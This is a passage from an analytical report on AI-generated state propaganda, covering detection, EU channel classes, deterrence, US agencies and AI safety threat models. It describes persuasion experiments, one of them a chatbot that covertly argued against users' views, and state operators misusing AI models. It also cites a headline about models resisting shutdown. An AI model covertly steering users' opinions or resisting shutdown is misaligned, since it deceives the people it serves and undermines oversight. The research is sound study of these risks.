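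The Kharg video, the drill posters, the embassy posts and the White House videos are all openly signed and don't depend on viewers believing the content is real, as a signal of resolve requires. But another aim explains each of them at least as well as signaling resolve does, usually pleasing people at home or winning attention abroad. The AI content took few resources to make. Where a government did commit serious resources, they went to ships or to control of broadcasters, and it could have committed them without the AI content.

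### What detection tools look for

Social media companies remove accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means using networks of fake accounts to mislead people while hiding who runs them. An embassy posting under its own name does not break this rule, however closely it coordinates with other embassies, but fake accounts that boost its posts do. Removing those accounts leaves the post up but lowers its view count, which may matter to officials in Tehran who judge the embassy by it.

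American law has a similar gap. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes how the Justice Department has used emergency economic powers, money laundering statutes and foreign agent laws against covert operations, including a Kremlin-backed network of AI personas that it disrupted in July 2024. Several states also require automated accounts to identify themselves, but an embassy's official account is already labeled as the embassy's.

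AI detectors estimate whether software generated a picture, recording or text. They could have helped the editors who published SalamPix's fake war photographs. But running one on a Lego-style video would only confirm what viewers already know, and the four words of "We've lost the keys" give a detector little text to analyze.

Provenance labels record where a file came from, in a visible notice or an invisible watermark. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated content. Google's watermark helped to show that the *Tehran Times* satellite picture was fake, which made it worthless as evidence to readers who knew. Labels are less useful when publishers ignore them, as Iranian state media did when they aired a flag crowd that TikTok had already labelled as AI. A label would not have weakened the embassy's video of Jesus knocking Trump into a pit of fire, because its message did not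 depend on viewers believing the footage was real.

These tools can establish who posted something or whether it is synthetic, but not what the post is for. X's rule on unlabelled war videos comes closer to addressing motive, because it suspends offenders from a payment scheme. FDD (2026), the Washington think tank where Lesser works, objects that the rule carries only financial penalties and covers only active conflicts. The rule gives people who fake battles for income a reason to comply, but it gives no such reason to an embassy, which isn't posting for X's money.

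The tools work much better against covert operations. In *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, Brandt describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. Readers who learn that the experts never agreed have no reason left to trust the institute.

### The EU's classes of state channel

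The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, classifies channels by how openly they are connected to a state. EEAS (2024) defines two overt classes and two covert ones, and EEAS (2026) gives each class's share of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in its 2025 investigations. The last column applies the definitions to cases from earlier sections.

| Class | Connection to the state | Share of channels | Example |
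|---|---|---|---|
| **Official state channels** | Overt: the state itself is publishing | 2.5% | An embassy's X account |
| **State-controlled outlets** | Overt: the state controls the outlet | 7% | The Chinese broadcaster CGTN |
| **State-linked channels** | Covert: a link exists, but the channel does not disclose it | 4.5% | Doppelgänger's copies of news sites |
| **State-aligned channels** | Covert: nobody has established a link, but the channel acts in the state's interest | 86% | Operation Overload |

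These are shares of channels, not of viewers, so an embassy with a huge following counts the same as a fake account with none. "Covert" may also be too strong for some state-aligned channels, whose owners might simply agree with Moscow. Even proof that accounts are fake does not always identify the state behind them. The EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X boosting both Operation Overload, which favours Russia, and Spamouflage, which favours China. It thinks the network was for hire.

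The data also cannot show how common signaling is, because the EEAS counts an incident only when somebody acted with intent to deceive. Official channels can meet that test. In 2025, for example, Russia's foreign intelligence service issued statements falsely alleging European plots to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and other channels then spread them. But a sincere threat or an obvious joke would not count, however many people saw it.

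The classes narrow the search for signals of resolve to overt channels. They aren't enough to identify a post's aim, since the same Iranian embassy accounts posted both missile threats and messages mourning civilians.

AI use is an even weaker guide. The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before, so a perfect AI detector would have missed nearly three quarters of the 2025 incidents.

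### Obvious and hidden AI

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) asked in *Generative Propaganda* whether the makers of AI content wanted people to notice the AI. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they interviewed "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also political consultants and influencers who made the content.

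One typology sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use is obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal promotes or attacks its subject. An obvious and flattering portrayal, such as a prime minister's face on a dancing rapper, is a "soft fake". An obvious attack is a "deep roast". A realistic portrayal that the candidate approves, such as a speech dubbed into another language, is an "auth fake". The term "deepfake" covers only attacks that hide the AI use. Defenders in both places had prepared mainly for deepfakes and saw relatively few.

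By this scheme, the embassy's Jesus video is a deep roast, and the anime film of Mojtaba Khamenei is a soft fake. The flag crowd is harder to classify. It promoted the Iranian government and hid its use of AI, which groups it with dubbed speeches, even though it showed a crowd that did not exist. Analysts therefore also need to ask whether the content works only if viewers believe something false.

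The Indian interviews weaken an inference that the signaling explanation often relies on, that a sender who doesn't try to hide the AI can't be trying to persuade anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, told the interviewers that his team had deliberately made an image of a candidate more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was not real. He still wanted to persuade them and thought he had. He said that people who understand the narrative "do not care whether the image is real".

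Creators also had legal and commercial reasons to make their use of AI obvious. The founder of one AI company added visible watermarks to his work in response to a national scandal over a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. A man who ran a successful Instagram page said clients would stop hiring him if they caught him doing something shady. Daepp and colleagues found that such fears did little to restrain foreign operators or anonymous accounts, which can delete their posts and start again under a new name.

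An embassy is a foreign operator, but it can't easily change its name. Fact-checkers caught the *Tehran Times* using a fake satellite image, but they couldn't have exposed the remark about keys by the embassy in Zimbabwe as a lie. A government might therefore choose obvious AI to ridicule an enemy without losing credibility, and this explanation doesn't require a theory about resolve.

However, the evidence that obvious fakes persuade people comes from those who make them professionally. Daepp and colleagues did not test voters, and Shrivastav described a domestic campaign.

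Taiwan's defenders worried more about the volume of posts than about any single fake. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the mass of posts that follows major events to a denial-of-service attack, in which so much traffic reaches a website that real visitors can't get through. AI also makes coordinated posting harder to spot. An Indian influencer said that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post similar captions, and that using ChatGPT to vary the captions avoids this.

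### Estimating the aim from several signs

Defenders often relied on context before turning to technical tools. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. An analyst can also use context to estimate what a post is for.

The percentages in this table are hypothetical. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sign is if the sender wants to show resolve than if the sender has another aim.

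| Sign | Probability if the aim is to show resolve | Probability under any other aim | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The state signs the post** | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1/7 |
| **The post sets a demand and a deadline** | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2/3 |
| **Forces move at about the same time** | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1/2 |

Suppose an analyst initially thinks that one in five state posts about a crisis is meant to show resolve, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the ratio for each sign, whether present or absent, gives the new odds. If the state signed the post, made a demand and moved forces, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 9, a probability of 90%. If it signed the post but made no demand and moved no forces, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.25, so the probability is still 20%. A covert post with neither a demand nor a troop movement has a probability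 of about 1%.

The drill posters were signed and coincided with ship movements but made no clear demand, so their odds are 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 2/3 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. That is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent once the aim is known, and the Eastern Theater Command releases signed posters with its large drills whatever their aim. If such posters coincide with military movements 50% of the time even when they have another aim, the ratio for military movements falls from 3 to 1.2 and the probability to about 38%.

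In the Kharg case, the two countries were already exchanging strikes, so an analyst could learn nothing about the video from force movements. The estimate is 33% with a signature and no demand. It also depends on the starting assumption, and an analyst who began at 5% would reach only about 65% after seeing all three signs.

Researchers could replace these invented figures if they had enough posts whose aims they knew from leaked plans, like those of the Social Design Agency. The result would still only estimate the aim, and a government that wants to look resolved may be bluffing.

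### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means getting a rival to decide against an action by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Deterrence by denial makes the action less likely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards.

The EEAS published a Deterrence Playbook in March 2026 that combines denial and punishment. It divides an operation into stages, from raising money to acquiring accounts to publishing content, and identifies tools for each stage. Digital regulation and public education mostly deny an operation success by limiting its reach or making people harder to fool. Sanctions and prosecutions punish the people responsible, though freezing a contractor's money also denies the contractor the means to continue.

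The results of sanctions so far are mixed. The EU has sanctioned about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its Ukraine sanctions regime and more than 50 under a newer regime for Russian destabilisation. The targets include the Social Design Agency and John Mark Dougan. In 2025 Doppelgänger's output was stable or slightly down, it set up fewer lookalike sites, and it seems to have stopped its usual posting on Meta's platforms, but it also began targeting Hebrew speakers. Operation Overload, which the EEAS has not attributed to anyone, significantly increased its activity and made more than 700 videos. This is consistent with sanctions having some effect on the people they name, but the EEAS did not test that. Russia also planned to spend 7% more on state-controlled media in 2026.

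All of this assumes a sender that wants to stay hidden and reach people. A sender that wants rivals to notice it loses very little from a takedown. An embassy's joke has usually reached journalists before a platform could remove it, and the removal would itself be news. DiResta and Goldstein told the McCourt School that operators who lose their accounts often move to smaller platforms or encrypted apps. They advise governments to fit their tools to each type of channel.

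Punishing a signal can make it more credible. Suppose a government loses nothing by posting a threat and values a reputation for resolve at 10. Resolved and irresolute governments both post, so the rival learns nothing about their resolve. The rival then announces sanctions on any government that posts such threats. A resolved government is more willing to bear losses, so it counts the sanctions as a loss of 6, while an irresolute one counts them as a loss of 12. Only the resolved government still posts, so the threat is now a costly signal from which the rival can infer resolve.

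The rival might welcome this, since it can now tell the two kinds of government apart. But it has also made its opponent's threats more believable. To deter both kinds, it would have to impose a penalty of more than 10 on each, and few governments would do that over a cartoon.

### Exposure and silence

Exposing a covert operation gives readers a reason to distrust it, and the EEAS hopes it will also drive away advertisers. The EEAS concedes, however, that exposure alone does not stop operations. Signed posts have no hidden author to expose, and some covert operators benefit from the attention, as the Social Design Agency did with its client.

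Investigators can reduce what operators gain from exposure by publishing how small an operation is, as Facebook did with an Iranian network in 2020. A report that describes only a network's ambitions may help the operators.

Ignoring an embassy's joke is reasonable, since a reply would give the sender more attention. Silence is much riskier when the content makes a false factual claim, because people who would have believed a correction never hear one.

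The claim that a US carrier was burning was of this kind, so the American government had good reason to contradict it. Central Command did so quickly and specifically. Sceptics could point out that the US military would deny a hit in any case, but a false denial about one ship is easy to disprove.

Trump's rebuke two weeks later was less useful. It drew attention to a video that Central Command had already contradicted, and it blamed Iran for pictures whose makers nobody had identified. Trump also denied that Iran's explosive boats existed, which gave anyone who knew about them a reason to doubt him about the carrier too. His complaint was also better proof than any view count that Washington had noticed the fakes, though there is no evidence that anyone in Tehran used it that way.

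A narrower correction would have avoided most of these problems. The Navy could have published dated footage of the undamaged ship once its position was no longer sensitive.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' proposals

In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt argued that Washington was badly prepared for propaganda that is "not fundamentally deceptive". She would use sanctions, exposure and cyber operations against the hidden parts of Iran's network, but not against open satire. She thinks rebutting a joke rarely works and risks making Washington look intimidated by plastic toys. The format also favours underdogs, and the United States can't credibly claim to be one.

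Brandt wants the government to keep the capacity to see the whole threat, and AI companies to publish more about how propagandists use their models. DT Next's *Strategic defiance Iran is trolling but US response is muted* appears to reprint an essay she wrote for the *New York Times* in May. It adds that the government should track trolling campaigns in real time and answer with clever, shareable messages, and it approves of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's March order that embassies push back on coordinated propaganda.

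Reports from AI companies have revealed things that no platform could see. Anthropic's documents showed what Iranian officials were planning, and DiResta notes that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to mass-produce articles. But such reports are unlikely to cover jokes that governments openly publish as their own, and propagandists can avoid these companies by running an open model themselves.

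Witty replies make sense if Iran is trying to persuade Americans or win their attention, which is how Brandt interprets the campaign. If Iran wanted to show resolve, a reply would at least confirm that Washington had noticed. But Tehran could also misread the reply, because an American joke about bombing is hard to tell apart from the White House's usual memes. It might mistake a joke meant to show calm for a threat, or a real threat for a joke. A government that wants to warn its rival should use plain language and another channel.

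Tracking campaigns in real time would help whatever Iran's aim is, especially if analysts compared the posts with tanker traffic and missile launches.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government facing a threatening post can mistake a bluff for resolve or dismiss real resolve as noise. Officials who believed Chinese state media before Pelosi's visit to Taiwan would have made the first error. An official who ignored Iran's "We've lost the keys" post because it was a joke might have made the second, since Iran did intend to keep the strait closed.

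The better choice depends on how much the government would lose from each error. Suppose conceding loses it 10, while standing firm loses it nothing if the rival is bluffing and 50 if the rival fights. Conceding to a bluff therefore loses 10 needlessly, and standing firm against a rival that fights loses 40 more than conceding would have. The government should concede if it sees more than a 20% chance that the rival will fight (0.2 × 50 = 10).

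Quiet preparation is often better than doing nothing or conceding. If moving supplies and alerting forces costs 3 and halves the damage from a war from 50 to 25, preparing is the best choice when the chance of war is between 12% and 28%. Below 12% the government should do nothing, and above 28% it should concede. An AI video should seldom move an official's estimate of that chance past either threshold, but ships leaving port might.

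These figures leave out what the rival learns. A government that yields to a bluff encourages more of them, so the harm from the first error is greater than 10. Frequent bluffs also make the second error more likely, because officials who have seen fifty empty threats may not look closely at the next threat.

Governments can make the first error about influence operations as well as about wars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* recounts a televised address in July 2026 in which Trump alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. The actions he cited involved acquiring voter rolls legally, and he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted the vote. A warning like that can give a foreign government an undeserved reputation for power over American elections. Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, made a similar point in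 a CNN report carried by KVIA, where he said he thought Americans' beliefs about foreign meddling were a bigger danger than the meddling.

### Who does this work in late 2026

American agencies organise much of this work around elections and have cut it back sharply. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt used to run, was the intelligence community's hub for this work. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, scaled the center back and moved its work to other parts of her office, ODNI. Republicans who supported the change said the center's efforts had suppressed conservative speech. The administration also closed the FBI's center for countering foreign influence, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

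ODNI then put two officials in charge of coordinating intelligence on election threats. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) noted that the 2026 annual threat assessment omitted foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade. In June, Senator Mark Warner complained that ODNI had taken no meaningful steps to coordinate with other agencies (Office of Senator Warner, *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings*, 2026). Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) also described weakening cooperation with states and industry.

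Several other American bodies still do part of the work:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offers states security assessments on request. In August it acknowledged on a call with state officials that foreign actors were trying to influence the midterms, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*.
- Cyber Command and the National Security Agency say that they continue to track and counter foreign threats to elections. In the spring their commander told senators he did not know whether the joint election group they had used before had been set up.
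- The State Department still does some analysis of foreign propaganda while promoting free expression as its main answer to disinformation, according to Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026).
- The Pentagon plans to spend $6 million on a centre for "cognitive warfare", as Intelligence Online's *Le Pentagone muscle la contre-influence via le National Center for Narrative Intelligence* (2026) reported in September.

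In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubts that this system can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities are growing.

Europe has been adding capacity to counter disinformation. The European External Action Service has worked on Russian disinformation since 2015, and in 2025 it launched a hub meant to turn analysis into faster responses. EU member states must agree unanimously on sanctions, while the European Commission and national regulators enforce the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess risks such as information manipulation. A European Centre for Democratic Resilience opened in February 2026 and is helping to draft an EU blueprint on foreign manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026). Its platform for outside researchers and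 fact-checkers should start work in spring 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026).

Most of these bodies look for deception or protect elections. Diplomats and military analysts presumably judge whether a signed threat makes war more likely. They can compare the threat with troop movements but may not know which fake accounts spread it. The EEAS has an advantage because it employs both diplomats and disinformation analysts.

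## AI threat models, persuasion tests and the measurement of harm

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what aim. AI companies and governments use threat models to decide what to test and guard against. If governments publish AI propaganda mainly to signal resolve, a threat model that assumes they aim to persuade would lead testers to measure the wrong thing. Some of the main documents assume that persuasion is the aim, but others allow for different ones.

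### What the documents assume

In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues listed three aims of influence operations: activating people who already hold a belief, persuading people of a view, and distracting them from something else. They also distinguished the effect of a message's content from the message's effect on trust in genuine reports. A message can distract people or reduce that trust even if nobody believes it.

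Their account still leaves out governments that want to be seen making a threat, partly because it covers only covert or deceptive efforts. They would try to stop an operation at four stages, the last of which is "belief formation". The remedies at that stage are media literacy campaigns and AI tools that help people judge what they read. These could help a viewer recognise that Trump's video of Kharg was made with AI, but the viewer would still know that Trump had posted it.

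Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions. Version 3.0 added a level for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The next version, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to 17 April 2026, kept the category. The framework lists it under misuse, next to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

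Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level exploratory and describes how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to AI that steers them explicitly or less explicitly, then measure their attitudes again and observe their behaviour. Because it also measures behaviour, the test could detect a message that frightened people without changing their opinions. But the test examines a model's influence on a participant and includes no government whose resolve the participant could judge.

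OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four major risks, and graded each from low to critical. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 kept only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

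The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, has a broader definition. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. The definition covers distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A company that follows the code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework omits persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with the code, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

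The code includes decision-makers, so it comes closest to covering the audience for a signal of resolve. But "distortion" would be an odd word for what happens when a foreign minister watches an openly published AI video and correctly concludes that a rival is serious.

The criticism that threat models assume persuasion therefore applies to Google's definition, but less to Goldstein and colleagues or the EU code. Several definitions also require deception, which is a related problem. In interviews in Taiwan and India, Daepp and colleagues found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an impact. This counts against threat models that assume deception, but not against those that assume persuasion, because a campaign can persuade people with pictures they know are artificial.

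Omitting signaling from a company's safety framework is also less serious than it might seem, because these frameworks are meant to identify new capabilities that make severe harm possible. A better model could make a great difference to persuasion. But if an embassy's video doesn't have to convince anyone, even a much better model would hardly improve it, so a capability threshold would have little to detect.

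### What AI can do in a conversation

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that AI propaganda signals resolve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

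The human persuaders had strong incentives, as the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Some debaters later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| **Randomly recruited members of the public** | 4.7 points |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 points |
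| **Top performers from a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 points |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 points |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 points |
| **AI** | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader made things up.

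Participants in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This might not matter to a propagandist trying to influence next week's election, but one who wanted to change how a country saw its rival would have to keep the conversations going.

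Getting people to talk at all may be harder. Participants in these experiments had agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight more weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

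Velez and colleagues then treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, but on a more sensitive scale combining three questions, they did detect a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations from the covert persuasion. The open conversation moved attitudes on that scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

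The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Its remarks were also brief, and people who received more of them did not change their minds more. Even so, users were more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

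Americans should be relatively easy to persuade on basic income, so the experiment may overstate how far a chatbot can shift opinion. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a determined company could have pushed harder. A foreign government would usually have more difficulty than such a company, because it doesn't control the chatbots its targets use and has to start conversations with strangers. Anthropic describes operators who avoided approaching strangers by cloning a real activist's account and using it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran.

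Together, the two studies suggest that access to an audience will often limit a state's influence more than the quality of its arguments does. This is a reason for persuasion tests to measure how often people encounter the material in ordinary use as well as how it affects them.

### From conversations to state propaganda

Most state propaganda consists of articles and videos, which don't require conversation. In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site belonging to a Russian-linked operation. The site copied other outlets' stories almost word for word until about 20 September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant.

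Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the switch, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. AI was almost certainly part of the reason, because the operators left fragments of their AI prompts in published articles, though other things may have changed at the same time.

To test whether the articles had become less convincing, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans using ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially increased readers' agreement with the articles' main points, and the difference between the sets was too small to distinguish from chance. Wack and colleagues consider their results consistent with an earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans, which compared covert propaganda with AI-written versions and was described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

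AI therefore made DC Weekly's propaganda more plentiful without making it noticeably more or less persuasive. This is consistent with the low engagement that Graphika found for similar operations, because survey participants have to read an article they might never have clicked on. Some of the site's stories did find readers. It helped spread a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim.

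State media can also persuade people openly. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly et al., 2025) reports an experiment in 19 countries that used real material from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) puts the number of participants at more than 6,000. Participants watched two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. Of those who saw the nature videos, 16% preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 54% of those who saw two Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points, perhaps because it was already popular.

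The Chinese videos also strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. This makes it harder to separate persuasion from signaling. A signal of strength should make viewers think the Chinese government is more capable, and the videos did this, but apparently because viewers accepted the videos' claims. Persuasion may therefore be the best way for a government to look strong.

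Two of the same researchers later found that Chinese state media could backfire. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) had more than 8,500 Americans spend four minutes on an imitation of TikTok. Among participants who could skip videos, as on the real app, clips from pro-China influencers raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale, while state media lowered it by 0.09. One of the state media clips with the most negative estimated effects showed Chinese troops marching in Moscow. But the most negative of all showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, so the estimates for individual videos deserve little weight.

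Incerti and colleagues did not ask whether China seemed more willing to fight, but they found that participants who had to watch the state media became more supportive of trade and security cooperation with China, even though they liked the country no better. This faintly resembles Huang's surveys, where propaganda made people less willing to protest without improving their opinion of the government. It is weak evidence, because the effect was much smaller and possibly zero in the larger group that could skip videos, and it is not statistically significant after the stricter corrections for testing many outcomes. The videos may also simply have argued for cooperation.

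A recent case from Texas shows how a false claim can reach people who never see the original post. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began there, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, and Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516.

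Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's AI Overview and Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot, were repeating the accusation the next morning. She attributes this to a "data void", a subject on which no reliable source has published yet. The operators may not have been targeting chatbots, but the chatbots gave an anonymous accusation the authority of an answer from Google or Microsoft.

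Brandt gives no estimate of how many people saw those answers or changed their vote. But the operation's aim is hard to explain without persuasion. The video could damage Talarico only if voters believed the accusation or began to wonder about it, and knowing that Russians had made it would give them a reason to dismiss it. A threat model that excluded persuasion because embassies post obvious cartoons would miss operations like this one.

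### What the Breakout Scale measures

Investigators who find a real operation can seldom survey its audience, so they often rate how far its content has spread. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published the Breakout Scale for this purpose with the Brookings Institution in 2020. An analyst counts the platforms where the content appears, then checks whether it has "broken out" of the communities where the operators planted it. The higher categories depend on who picks up the content next.

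| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| **One** | It stays in one community on one platform |
| **Two** | It is on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on just one |
| **Three** | It breaks out on several platforms |
| **Four** | Mainstream media outside the social platforms carry it |
| **Five** | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| **Six** | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

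Anthropic applied the scale in its September 2026 report on misuse and put two commercial operations in Category Two. One, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. The other, a Turkish company's platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, managed about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic put the work of the three Iranian propaganda institutions in Category Three, along with a Bangladeshi operation that used Claude to write fake news for rural viewers.

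A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. It broadcast daily on a radio station in the capital, Bangui, and local news outlets carried its content. The operators also used Claude to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss.

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the widest genuine audience when state media broadcast it on FM, satellite and shortwave radio and on global television. This fits Huang's point that it takes a strong state to impose propaganda on an audience. However, Anthropic can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, and it stopped some operations before they could build an audience. Material distributed by state media also isn't necessarily an open signal. The station in Bangui, for example, presented Russian messages as local journalism.

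None of these ratings measures what audiences came to think. A Category Four broadcast may persuade no one, yet it ranks above a Category One message that convinces the only person who matters to the operation. Category Six comes closest to measuring an effect, but an operation can qualify by calling for violence even if nobody acts on it. Analysts also have to check that the spread is real. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views to give each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

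The scale is an especially poor guide to signals of resolve. News coverage of the embassy's joke about the lost keys would count towards a high rating whether the joke made Iran look determined or frivolous. The 1962 report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties reached Khrushchev, though its audience was tiny by comparison.

### Outcomes that fit signaling

To test whether propaganda signals resolve, researchers need to measure the things that a successful signal would change.

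| Outcome | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived resolve** | The estimated chance that the sender would fight, or how long it would hold out | Ordinary participants may judge differently from officials |
| **Willingness to protest or resist** | Whether people would join a protest, or help to defend their country | Frightened people may hide their views |
| **Support for concessions** | A choice between giving way, waiting and sending reinforcements | People may dislike the sender too much to reward it |
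| **Official attention** | Denials, briefings, changes of alert level and hours of analysts' time | Officials can notice a post without learning anything from it |

Researchers should measure perceived resolve and support for concessions together, because the first can rise while the second falls, as happened among Taiwanese participants in the Asia Society experiment. Measuring only resolve would have made that result look like a success for Beijing.

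Official attention is easier to observe than the other outcomes, but also easier to misread. Taiwan's denial of the drone flight and Central Command's denial of a hit on the carrier show that officials noticed a claim and thought it worth answering, but not that anyone became more afraid of China or Iran. An operator who wants to impress a client can still cite a denial as proof of success, so investigators should look for reactions that take more effort, such as a change in patrols or in the number of analysts assigned to a threat.

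Deciding what counts as harm is also harder. If Beijing would go to war over a certain step, a video that convinced Washington of this could prevent a disaster. The same change in Washington's estimate would be harmful if Beijing was bluffing and Washington gave something up. People who test AI persuasion have a similar problem, since AI can also persuade people of true things, but they can often check whether a claim is true, whereas nobody can look up how many losses a foreign government would accept.

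Researchers could partly address this problem with past crises whose outcomes are known. They could give experienced analysts a summary of each crisis with the names removed, show half of them the government's posts as well, and ask all of them to estimate the probability that the government went on to use force. Posts that made the forecasts more accurate contained useful information about resolve, while posts that made them less accurate were misleading, and the size of the error would be a rough measure of harm. Obscure crises would work better because analysts might recognise famous ones.

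### A survey that separates belief from resolve

Suppose a government posts an AI video of its missiles destroying an enemy base. Researchers want to know whether the video makes the government look more willing to fight, and whether viewers have to believe it for that to happen. They recruit 4,000 people, describe the dispute to all of them, and randomly assign 1,000 to each of four groups:

- The first group sees no video.
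- The second sees the video as the government posted it.
- The third sees the same post with a note explaining that AI made the footage and that no strike took place.
- The fourth sees the video with the same note, but under the name of an unknown private user.

Everyone then says whether the strike happened and whether the government would go to war rather than back down. The results below are invented.

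| Group | Believe the strike happened | Think the government would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **No video** | 10% | 50% |
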